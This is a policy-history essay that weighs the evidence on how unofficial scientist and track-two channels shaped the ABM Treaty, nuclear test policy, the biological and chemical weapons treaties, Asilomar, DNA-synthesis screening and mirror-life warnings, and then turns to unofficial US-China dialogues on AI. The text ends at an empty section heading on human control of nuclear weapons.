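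The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* covers the three days in Moscow that followed. The seven Americans included Jerome Wiesner, formerly President Kennedy's science adviser, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, who turned to AI at the end of his life. Doty told the hosts that his group's views on the strategic balance were close to the administration's, although its members spoke as individuals. Two of his colleagues explained the multiple warheads as an answer to Soviet ABMs. Several other Soviet participants sat silently at the back. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies military, arms-industry and KGB figures among those present. The term "track two" fits the meeting only loosely, because the Americans came with an official briefing and Soviet officials were in the room.

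The Soviet hosts' own agenda included ways of reducing ABM systems and keeping them "thin", so the usual story, in which the Americans taught and the Soviets learned, is also too simple. One of the hosts, V. M. Khvostov, was pleased to hear the Americans discuss attack and defence together, which he considered a change since a 1964 Pugwash meeting in Udaipur. Wiesner acknowledged that the Soviets had been linking the two for some time, and that the Americans at Udaipur were only beginning to assess the effect of ABMs. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wanted to talk about the Vietnam War, which he called a great gulf between the two sides.

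Some of the American scientists also had private access to their own government, with disappointing results. In January 1967 President Lyndon Johnson discussed ABMs with McNamara, the military chiefs and several past and present science advisers, including Wiesner, according to the White House's *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967). That September McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin ABM system. Wiesner had not prevented the decision, although he told the Moscow meeting that he thought ABMs unsettling unless both sides had given up their offensive weapons.

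### The argument over the ABM Treaty

The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two ABM sites each, cut to one in 1974, which ruled out a defence of either country's whole territory. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Scholars who credit the scientists disagree about which group mattered most.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, argues that American scientists influenced arms control mainly through Washington. In his account, an American epistemic community, made up of several factions, developed the theory of arms control. The US government then selected its ideas as the basis for negotiation, and the ideas spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, focuses instead on the effect of transnational contacts inside the Soviet Union, and argues that Soviet scientists whom the Americans had persuaded made the case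 to their own leaders.

Both arguments depend on what Soviet leaders heard and believed, and the evidence for that is thin. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes from Russian Peace and Democracy, records that Evangelista found less in the Soviet archives than he had hoped. He has since written on ISSF, an online forum for historians of security, that newer research on the Soviet scientists gives a much richer account than he could.

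Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to Soviet leaders, though secrecy might explain why. The scientists certainly had the connections to do so. Soviet leaders also noticed when a scientist and a military official on their own delegation disagreed about ABMs at a 1967 conference. The Soviet government came to give strategic reasons for limiting ABMs, both publicly and privately, that resembled the American scientists' argument. That would normally count as a good result on the text test, but Soviet leaders may have borrowed the Americans' terms only to show that they were ready to negotiate.

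Participants on both sides credit the talks with influence. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* describes a 1980s letter in which a committee of Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had played key roles in convincing senior Soviet physicists that missile defence was futile. The committee was asking whether the Americans had changed their minds, so it had a reason to remind them of past success. Opponents also exaggerate the scientists' influence. *The Pugwash Connection*, a polemic on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, accuses the scientists of making US military policy their captive.

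Soviet leaders had several other reasons to sign. American officials made the strategic case to them directly, before and during the negotiations. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, wanted some arms agreement to improve relations with Washington. He and his colleagues may also have concluded that ABMs would never work well, in which case they gave up very little.

The American government had its own strategic reasons, which *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) documents from official files. Among other things, it wanted to slow the Soviet build-up of offensive missiles, and it had its ABM programme to trade. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, Kissinger gives much of the credit for the 1972 agreements to his almost daily exchanges with Dobrynin, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. Those talks were secret but official, since by then Kissinger was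 President Nixon's national security adviser.

Rani considers two possibilities about equally likely. The first is that the Soviet leaders' technical advisers had all lost faith in anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), and the leaders would have accepted limits whether or not the strategic argument persuaded them. The second, Evangelista's view, is that some advisers were still optimistic and the scientists' concerns were crucial. Rani nevertheless calls the ABM Treaty a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, which one reader found hard to reconcile with even odds. Another pointed out that a famous success is little guide to ordinary dialogues. Rani replied that the purpose was to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best.

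There is strong evidence that the meetings changed the minds of some Soviet scientists, and fair evidence that those scientists could reach their leaders. The odds that the treaty would have been much different without the meetings are roughly even. Even if the meetings did matter, the leaders were already partly receptive.

### Advice in favour of weapons and tests, 1957

Private access also helped people who wanted more weapons. On 24 June 1957 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, took three scientists from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to see Eisenhower. They were Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, Ernest Lawrence, the laboratory's director, and Mark Mills, the head of its theoretical division. In a meeting that lasted 45 minutes, according to Time, they told the President that with more tests they could develop "clean" bombs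 with little radioactive fallout, and they argued against a test ban.

Teller and Lawrence's laboratory existed to design and test nuclear weapons, so they had a clear conflict of interest, although they may well have believed what they told Eisenhower. He had little reason to discount it, because he thought them eminent in their field and was hearing one side of a dispute among scientists.

The evidence that Teller and Lawrence influenced Eisenhower comes from one of their opponents. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records an October meeting at which Isidor Rabi, a physicist on Eisenhower's scientific advisory committee, told him that accepting the two men's views had been a great mistake. Eisenhower did not deny having accepted them. He answered that he had seen Teller and Lawrence because Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had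 asked him to. Rabi's statement is better evidence than a lobbyist's claim of his own influence, because Rabi regretted the influence and was speaking to Eisenhower, who knew most about it.

The timing is also consistent with Teller and Lawrence having influenced Eisenhower. "Clean" weapons had become a public issue by mid-July, when his staff reminded him that Khrushchev had called it stupid to discuss them, according to ICAAD's *Pre-press conference briefing* (1957). In August he approved Hardtack, the next series of tests. But he had first insisted on hearing from Strauss, who noted this that day in *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1957). Strauss saw the President far more often than Teller or Lawrence did, so his influence is hard to separate from theirs. Eisenhower also worried about how a sudden reversal would look to the public and to America's allies.

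Rabi had offered a technical argument for at least considering a halt to testing. His committee believed the Soviet missile warhead had a defect that more tests would help the Soviets discover. Strauss questioned the committee's assumptions. Eisenhower asked Rabi whether the rival groups respected each other, then said the scientists should meet and try to resolve the matter. That is close to Krishna and Morgan's remedy of letting opposed experts rebut each other.

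The laboratory's influence faded within about a year. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, argued that further testing would help the Soviet weapons programme more than the American one, according to a memo in the Nuclear Secrecy collection. Four outside advisers accepted the memo's case for suspending tests. *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (Greene, 1958) records that by July 1958 the President expected to have to make a political decision soon and was inclined to tell the Atomic Energy Commission to add any tests it really needed to the current series. The United States joined the moratorium later that year. The White House meeting probably helped delay a halt to testing, but other advisers and foreign pressure overcame its influence.

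In a secret report of November 1957, the Gaither panel, a group of outside experts commissioned by Eisenhower, also called for stronger forces, including more missiles, and a national programme of fallout shelters. It warned that America's strategic position relative to the Soviet Union would be at its strongest for only the next two or three years, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume III*. The administration spent months working out its response, so the report clearly reached the agenda. But the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, a month before the report, which would have brought demands for more missiles anyway. Eisenhower never built shelters on the scale the panel wanted.

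The study affected its staff director, Wiesner, differently. In a passage quoted by Adler, Wiesner recalled that its conclusions had convinced him that no defence effort could prevent an enormous loss of life in a major nuclear war. He became one of the leading scientists working for arms control, and ten years later he was in Moscow arguing against ABMs.

### Bombs and models

Some of this applies to AI, where officials also depend on outside experts and rival governments also use unofficial talks. The nuclear cases suggest that persuading a government to study a danger is easier than persuading it to adopt a particular remedy, and that officials persuaded in private may change their minds after meeting another adviser.

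The biggest difference from AI is that the US government owned its bombs, paid for the laboratory at Livermore and held the secret test results. When Eisenhower heard conflicting advice, he could order scientists with access to the same secrets to debate it. Companies own today's frontier models, so a minister who doubts a company's account of its model may need that company's permission to let another expert examine it, unless the law gives the government a right of access.

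Ownership also changes what a treaty can do. The two governments that signed the ABM Treaty controlled every missile it covered. Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would have to make companies comply, and those companies might have helped to draft the limits. In the nuclear cases, Teller and Lawrence most resemble today's AI executives, because their laboratory would have lost work under a test ban. The Pugwash scientists are a poorer match, since few of them stood to lose money if missile defence stopped. Cyrus Eaton, who paid for their first meeting, did not own any missiles that a treaty would have limited.

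## What archives show about private channels in biological and chemical weapons policy

Biology is a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, because universities and companies own most of the laboratories that a government would have to control. The state owned the biological weapons that Nixon gave up in 1969. By 1975, however, scientists were advising governments on rules that would restrict their own research, and companies later did the same.

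### Germs and toxins, 1969–70

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, became involved in biological weapons policy almost by accident. In 1963 Paul Doty, who later led the American scientists in Moscow, got him a summer job at the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Meselson visited Fort Detrick, the centre of the Army's biological weapons programme, where a colonel told him that the Army made anthrax spores because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalls thinking that this was an excellent reason to stop. Most countries could not afford nuclear weapons, so the United States had nothing to gain from introducing a strategic weapon that they could afford.

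Matthew Meselson's papers on biological weapons had little effect until Henry Kissinger, a friend he knew from lunches at Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. When the two ran into each other at Boston airport, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson promised to write him some papers. Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018) reports that Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, called Meselson more responsible than anyone else in the world for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, though Carter was speaking at an event in honour of Meselson's 88th birthday.

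Government files show a larger role for Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary. Wampler (2001) published the main documents in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*. On 30 April 1969, Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy because he expected criticism of it to grow. Kissinger ordered the study four weeks later. By November, Laird wanted to limit biological research to defense and guarding against technological surprise, and a State Department official advised the Secretary of State to back him. The President's science advisers had already recommended giving up biological weapons and destroying the stocks.

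On 25 November Nixon renounced all biological weapons and limited research to defence. The wording of the decision also shows Laird's influence. The State Department's list of official papers, *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, includes minutes from that summer in which Laird told his staff to stop using the term "CBW" because it lumped two separate programmes together. The first item in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) abolishes the term.

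Doubts about the weapons' military value also made them easier to give up. Germs take days to make anyone ill, and the wind affects whom they reach. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and nerve gas to respond to one. According to Meselson, the military's Joint Chiefs of Staff dislike giving up anything, but a president can overrule that reluctance more easily than a belief that a weapon is essential.

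Meselson had a private channel during the review. In July 1969 he and Doty chaired a one-day meeting of 29 people, including a member of Kissinger's staff and an official from the arms control agency. The president of the Salk Institute, which co-sponsored the meeting, sent Kissinger a summary (Slater, 1969). The group thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, and was very interested in a proposal that the United States renounce them on its own. Four months later, Nixon did roughly what the proposal described.

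The group had less success with its other concerns. Much of the letter was about tear gas, which American troops were using in Vietnam. The group worried about exempting tear gas from the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war, but the administration continued to treat it as permitted. The group also wanted a commission of experts and a thorough debate before the government announced a policy. Kissinger replied that the official study was well under way. A staff memo in the same collection as Slater's letter mentions one paper that Meselson sent during the review, on the Geneva Protocol.

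On the evening of Nixon's announcement, Meselson telephoned Kissinger and asked whether his paper had been any use. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together. According to the White House notes of the call, he added, "We did it quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection." Kissinger may have been flattering a friend about the paper, but his remark about secrecy is more informative because it suggests that the private process helped keep opponents from organising.

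Meselson (2010) described himself to Kissinger's biographer, Niall Ferguson, as an informal consultant "on the periphery". He gave Kissinger much of the credit because Kissinger had made every agency argue both for and against each option. Meselson's public campaigning may have mattered more than his private papers. He had co-written a 1967 letter to President Johnson on chemical and biological weapons, which 5,000 scientists signed. Laird asked for the review because he expected more such criticism.

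The case for Meselson's private influence is much stronger on toxins, poisons that living things produce, such as the one that causes botulism. Nixon had renounced biological weapons but kept chemical ones, and officials disagreed about which category toxins belonged to. In December 1969 Michael Guhin, the Kissinger aide who had attended the July meeting, recommended defining them as chemicals. In January Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, "What Policy for Toxins?", which argued for treating them as biological weapons.

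Meselson argued that toxins were less useful in war than nerve gas because a gas mask was enough to stop them, whereas nerve gas also penetrates the skin and forces an enemy to wear cumbersome suits. He warned that poorer countries might copy the United States if it developed toxin weapons, and that keeping them would damage the President's credibility. He quoted a *Washington Post* editorial saying that Nixon could "scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

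Guhin summarised the paper for Kissinger and included that line. He told the gathering that Harvard Magazine covered that he had also used it when he briefed Kissinger, thinking the words were Meselson's own. In February Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made. Meselson says in the Statecraft interview that Kissinger had recommended a compromise that would have allowed toxins made chemically, without living organisms. In 2010 he wrote that Kissinger had recommended a full ban "in the end". Both accounts can be true only if Kissinger changed his advice late.

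Meselson recalled Kissinger telling him that the passage about credibility was the only part that mattered to Nixon, but this is a secondhand account of Nixon's view. The State Department also wanted a full ban, and anyone in the White House could have read the published editorial. Still, the paper arrived between Guhin's first recommendation and the decision, and Guhin thought he was quoting it. The evidence for Meselson's influence therefore meets the timing and text tests far more convincingly on toxins than on biological weapons as a whole.

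### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some feared that these recombinant bacteria might spread disease, so they paused some of their experiments and arranged a conference at Asilomar, California, to decide how to proceed safely.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that they invited scientists doing or considering recombinant DNA research, experts on its hazards, and people the session chairmen had picked. They did not ask governments to send official representatives, though US government agencies paid for the meeting. Of the 155 participants, 21 came from the news media. The organisers limited attendance to encourage frank discussion, and wanted the tapes kept in an archive that nobody could copy from.

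Small groups of specialists drafted papers beforehand, and the organisers wrote a provisional statement at the end of the third day. In the final session the participants argued over it section by section and voted on changes by a show of hands. Many of the voters had a professional stake in letting the research continue. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025) recounts in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, thought they should simply get on with the research and heckled that nobody could even measure the risks.

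Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at the meeting, recalls in a report by Connecticut Public (2025) that they warned the scientists that if they did nothing, others who were less well informed and less sympathetic to their enthusiasm would step in. Cobb thinks the participants accepted safety rules because they feared harsher federal regulation. If so, the government influenced the meeting without saying anything, much as the farm lobbies in Dür's example influence the European Commission because it anticipates their response.

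The agreement allowed most of the research to go ahead under precautions that matched its estimated risk. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg et al., 1975) set out four levels of physical containment. At the lowest, for experiments with minimal risk, scientists would wear laboratory coats and not eat or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks, shower on leaving, and treat the waste and air before releasing them. The second barrier was biological containment, which meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

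The risk estimates were partly guesses. The participants thought DNA from warm-blooded animals was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, so random pieces of it required stricter precautions than DNA from cold-blooded animals. They also agreed to put off some experiments, including those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned the principle into policy. Its advisory committee on recombinant DNA first met the day after Asilomar ended. In June 1976 the agency issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate grades for weakened bacteria. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* describes the Asilomar rules as the model for the NIH's. The text test and the timing support this, but the agency's committee and outside critics argued over the details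 for more than a year before the guidelines were issued. The guidelines applied to NIH-funded research and did not bind private companies.

The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, argues that the organisers of Asilomar designed the meeting to support a decision already made, that the NIH would develop voluntary controls. The dates support her argument, because the NIH had set up its advisory committee in October 1974, before the meeting. In Wright's view, the organisers therefore had to exclude the most basic questions about the technology's future military, industrial and medical uses.

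Weapons were the clearest omission from the discussions at Asilomar. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) reports that many participants were worried about them, but the organisers feared an alarmist overreaction and ruled the subject out. The organisers said that the Biological Weapons Convention already covered it. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation were involved in it. The other participants could hardly have known that, but a discussion might have raised the convention's lack of inspectors.

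One of the five subjects on the Asilomar programme was "ethical and legal concerns", but the organisers did not ask the public whether the research should go ahead. Journalists could report what happened, but nobody represented the people living near the laboratories. A critique that the Center for Genetics and Society republished argues that Asilomar's real legacy was a model of self-regulation, which may win the public's acquiescence while preserving scientists' authority.

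Participants also said little about money, though scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended. A few weeks before the meeting, Paul Berg, its chairman, was horrified to learn that two universities had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out, the whole exercise would have looked like a way to get rich quickly. Berg's reaction suggests he had no such plan, but participants can't allow for a conflict of interest they don't know about.

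David Baltimore, one of the organisers, defends the meeting in *Asilomar* (2017) as a landmark in which scientists grappled with their responsibility to society. The narrow agenda also made agreement easier, because a four-day meeting could settle on laboratory precautions but probably not on the future of genetic engineering. Cobb saw the difference at an anniversary meeting in 2025, where some 300 people discussed a much wider range of subjects and produced 27 separate statements instead of one agreement. This defence justifies the decision to concentrate on safety, but it does not explain why the scientists who wanted to do the experiments should also have chosen who voted on them.

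### Chemical makers and drug makers

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, lets international inspectors into commercial chemical plants. Chemical companies helped make these inspections workable. Monsanto and DuPont each released staff to help the negotiators, according to Meselson's account in Statecraft, and governments and companies held trial inspections at working plants. Their experts helped settle which records inspectors could see and whether they could take samples. The companies also wanted to make sure the treaty would not seriously hurt them.

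The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. In the 1990s its members began negotiating a protocol to add them, including visits to factories that might be able to make weapons. The American drug makers' association, PhRMA, opposed visits to its members' plants. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the protocol, and the talks collapsed.

Fear for trade secrets does not easily explain why the industries differed. Roy Vagelos, the former head of Merck, told Meselson he thought chemical makers had more to hide than drug companies. A rival who learned how to make a bulk chemical for a few pennies less could take their customers. A drug's price has little to do with its production cost, and patents protect the company if a visitor copies its methods. Vagelos said drug companies would welcome verification as long as inspectors stayed out of the research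 laboratories.

Biotechnology companies had more reason to worry than Vagelos's argument suggests. A sample of a specially bred microbe can contain what makes a product valuable, and a thief could grow more of it. Biological inspections were also less likely than chemical ones to find anything, because a country needs tonnes of a chemical for a serious arsenal but can grow a biological weapon from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines. A drug company could therefore reasonably ask why it should risk an inspection that might prove nothing.

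Chemical companies also had more to gain than drug makers. Meselson says that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a 1962 book about pesticides, had made "chemistry" a bad word, and that the industry liked the idea of opposing chemical weapons. The treaty restricted trade in some chemicals with countries that did not join, so American companies had a commercial reason to want the United States to join. Drug makers had no comparable reputation to repair, and biological weapons were already illegal.

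Meselson blames the failure of the protocol on PhRMA, which he calls a new organisation that had never asked the companies' chief executives what they thought. But the association dates from 1958, under an earlier name, which weakens his account. Vagelos had also retired from Merck before the negotiations began, so his opinion does not show what the company's managers wanted in 2001. Still, a trade association can be more cautious than some of its members, and officials who consult only the association will not learn of the difference.

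Bush's officials gave three reasons for rejecting the protocol, according to Wampler. They doubted it could detect cheating, feared it would interfere with biodefence research, and wanted to protect confidential business information. Only the third was mainly an industry concern. The administration also rejected other international agreements in which drug makers had no stake, so it might well have rejected this one even without their opposition. PhRMA's resistance probably weakened the draft and made it easier to reject.

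Governments had strong reasons to want a chemical weapons treaty whatever the companies thought. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had shown the danger, and by 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy most of their own stocks. The chemical industry mainly contributed to the inspection rules, and its support later helped get the treaty through the US Senate. For both biological and chemical weapons, industry had more influence over the details of an agreement than over whether governments wanted one.

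### Screening orders for DNA

Some companies make DNA from genetic sequences that customers send them, so someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus. In November 2009 five of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and published a common screening protocol. Members promised to compare each ordered gene with the sequences of dangerous organisms, have an expert review suspicious matches, check the customer's identity, and keep records for at least eight years.

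The US Department of Health and Human Services published draft guidance on screening DNA orders the same month and a final version in October 2010. It recommended similar checks on sequences and customers and asked companies to keep records for eight years. The guidance was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA at least 200 base pairs long. It focused on pathogens and toxins that US law already controlled, while the consortium checked orders against a broader list.

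The government and the companies most likely borrowed from each other, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the government copied the companies. A federal advisory board had recommended screening in 2006, and officials consulted companies while preparing the draft. The companies knew that guidance was coming and may have written their protocol partly to influence it.

The larger suppliers had a commercial interest in a rule that applied to everyone, because screening costs money and a company that checks its orders can lose business to one that does not. The consortium's members may have hoped that Washington would remove this disadvantage, but the 2010 guidance did not, because their competitors could ignore it.

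In October 2023 the department widened its guidance to cover RNA, single-stranded DNA and the makers of benchtop machines that print DNA. It also asked suppliers to screen for sequences as short as 50 units by October 2026. President Joe Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023 too, after AI companies had briefed officials on biological risks. The order led to a rule that scientists with federal funding must buy from suppliers that screen.

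In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that rule within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version, so at the start of 2026 the United States had voluntary guidance but no federal law requiring all DNA suppliers to screen. American policy still depended largely on the companies' willingness to follow the protocol they had published sixteen years earlier. The European Commission had proposed compulsory screening in December 2025.

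### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of DNA and builds its proteins from the same form of amino acids. Chemists already make mirror-image molecules as possible drugs, partly because the body is slow to break them down. A whole bacterium made of such molecules might escape the immune system for the same reason, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it.

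Some biologists who had hoped to create mirror cells discussed these dangers privately with immunologists, ecologists and security experts before they went public. Thirty-eight scientists published a warning in the journal *Science* in December 2024, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They wrote that they had begun as sceptics but had become deeply concerned. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

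Scientists chose who took part in the early discussions of mirror bacteria, as they had at Asilomar. But most participants at Asilomar in 1975 voted to let their own research continue, while several of the people behind the 2024 warning advised against one of their own goals. In the cheap-talk model, a warning that runs against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. The scientists behind the 2024 warning also had little money at stake, since nobody was selling mirror bacteria, although the warning could bring them attention and grants to study the danger.

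The discussion of mirror life opened up quickly. It was one of the main subjects at the 2025 Asilomar anniversary, where participants considered how to ban such research or ensure that scientists did it responsibly. Cobb reports that the statements on mirror life and other specific threats were more detailed than those on broader social questions. Also in 2025, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee issued a non-binding recommendation for a worldwide precautionary moratorium on making mirror cells, and the UK's Government Office for Science examined the risks.

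Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before it makes money, because restricting it becomes much harder once large financial interests are involved. There is still time to have that debate about mirror bacteria. Mirror-image drugs already have commercial value, and the 2024 warning did not call for a ban on them. The scientists probably avoided the kind of opposition that drug makers had mounted against inspections, but governments still have to decide how far research on mirror molecules may go before it becomes a step towards a living cell.

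## What participants say about unofficial US-China talks on AI

Most of the evidence about unofficial US-China talks on AI comes from the participants, because government files on AI diplomacy are still closed. Historians of Pugwash, by contrast, can check its members' claims against government files. Many participants in the AI talks hope to hold more of them, and need officials and donors to think the meetings are worthwhile. Their accounts are most convincing when they describe how a meeting worked, or concede that something other than the talks changed a government's position.

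### Who takes part

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a count of 12 track two dialogues on AI between China and the West. Former officials dominate some, and scientists or companies dominate others.

Most participants in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue on military AI, which began in 2019, are former officials or security specialists. They include Edelman, his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass, who also worked on China policy in government, and Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The two institutions hold the meetings in neutral countries with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. At the ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six entries in a glossary, including "autonomous weapons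 systems" and "lethality". They compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, without trying to agree on shared ones.

In July and October 2023, scientists and policy specialists from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere held separate talks in Geneva with people from Tsinghua and Chinese state institutions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that American, British and Chinese officials knew about the meetings in advance. The participants wanted to encourage spending on safety research. One source argued that nobody could set international safety standards unless this group agreed on them. That may be true, but requiring the group's agreement would also give the companies a large say in the standards.

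Scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series associated with the nonprofit Safe AI Forum. The group publishes joint statements, so outsiders can trace its ideas more easily. IAPS notes that some people from Chinese companies signed the Beijing statement.

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a nonprofit in New York, and the China-U.S. Green Fund convene a broader dialogue on the digital economy, with former officials, academics and people from industry. After its eighth round, in Beijing, the group published its recommendations in the National Committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). The group called for official talks on AI safety, an agreement between the two countries not to attack each other's AI data centres, and a separate dialogue between leading AI companies and safety experts on losing control of AI.

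The same document recommends replacing broad restrictions on advanced chips with permits for uses that do not affect national security. The Chinese delegation included the executive secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and an executive of a silicon wafer manufacturer. Both had a conflict of interest, though it is not obvious whether they would gain or lose from looser controls, which would also let foreign competitors back into the Chinese market.

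Some prominent Americans have acted more or less on their own. In May 2023, Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, were warning publicly about AI, according to Fortune (2023). Kissinger feared that humans might lose control of it, and Schmidt said that the United States was only slightly ahead of China. In July, Kissinger met Xi Jinping in Beijing. BBC's *Xi Jinping meets Henry Kissinger as US seeks to defrost China ties* reported that US officials stressed he had gone of his own accord.

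A former head of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing dismissed Kissinger's visit as "nostalgia at best", according to Semafor, which also described the visit as part of China's effort to influence Washington outside diplomatic channels. Beijing had given Bill Gates and Elon Musk similar welcomes. Kissinger's visit came four months before Xi and President Biden agreed to hold talks on AI, but the timing matters only if Kissinger and Xi discussed AI and Xi acted on the conversation.

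Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive who wrote a book on AI with Kissinger and Schmidt, has held unofficial exchanges with people at Tsinghua, according to the Wall Street Journal, as cited in Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*.

### From a role-play to the Pentagon

To affect policy, an idea from one of these meetings has to reach someone with authority. Two Americans who attended a May 2024 meeting in Thailand explain how that happens in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. One is Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and the other is a former senior official who declined to be named. The article does not name the meeting's convener or funder.

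Their group began discussing AI in about 2018. By 2020 its members were drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, but the two sides misunderstood each other until they wrote their definitions down. Shanahan recalled that where the Americans might say "system", the Chinese might use a word that translates as "platform".

According to the former official, the Chinese participants preferred to discuss broad principles, so the group tested them on imaginary accidents. In one role-play between two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hit the other's plane and killed the pilot. The weapon's owner had to persuade the other country that an algorithm had failed and that nobody had intended an attack. The players realised that a hostile country would never believe this unless the owner had already done a lot of work on safety standards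 and openness about its technology.

The group therefore started writing standards for testing military AI, including rules for investigating accidents. Neither country was likely to let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the draft had to give each side some reason to trust that the other would find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the problem.

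Before the Thailand meeting, the Americans discussed their plans with Pentagon officials working on policy and emerging technology, and arranged to meet them again afterwards. One participant said that former officials can also tell old colleagues "over a beer" what they heard. The participant could only hope that the same thing happened in China.

Some discussions were less constructive. When the group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested that weapons should be 75% safe. The Americans were shocked, and he asked whether the result would be "one dead American". The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking. If the Chinese official was serving at the time, the meeting was technically track 1.5.

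This account is fairly good evidence that the group's ideas reached American officials, because the Pentagon could easily have denied the briefings. It does not show that the Pentagon adopted any of the draft standards.

### The Woodside summit and the Geneva talks

Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI probably would not have been among the summit's seven planned results without unofficial, or "track two", talks. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to get comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

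That account of agenda setting is plausible. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had been meeting for four years by then, and Brookings says it worked discreetly in part to give the governments enough confidence to talk directly. But the claim comes from an anonymous person who has a stake in track two and who hedged it. Beran's firsthand account of the military talks, which the leaders agreed to resume at the same summit, is better evidence.

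Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described the Woodside summit to the Los Angeles Times in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). He said that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced in private that AI required some cooperation, though they felt less urgency than the Americans did. He did not say who had convinced them. Both governments had other reasons to raise the subject. ChatGPT had made AI a public issue a year earlier, and China had taken part in Britain's AI safety summit two weeks before Woodside. Unofficial talks may have made the agreement easier, but the evidence that they were necessary is weak.

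Tech Policy Press credits unofficial dialogues with helping to lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva in May 2024, which it describes as focused on military AI. But four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames a mismatch between the American technical experts, who came to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese foreign policy specialists, who wanted the controls lifted.

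The talks produced no joint statement or project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, although both governments called them constructive. On the Brookings podcast, Hass called them "shambolic" and said the two sides arrived with different expectations because diplomats had not prepared properly.

The failure is awkward for advocates of track two. The Brookings-Tsinghua group had met nine times, and Brookings had published a list of suitable topics a few weeks earlier, yet the governments had not agreed on what to discuss. Perhaps the officials who planned the talks ignored the unofficial ones, or perhaps what the Chinese experts said in private poorly reflected their government's position. Hass's explanation may also be right, but he helps to run the dialogue and blames only the officials.

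### Human control of nuclear weapons

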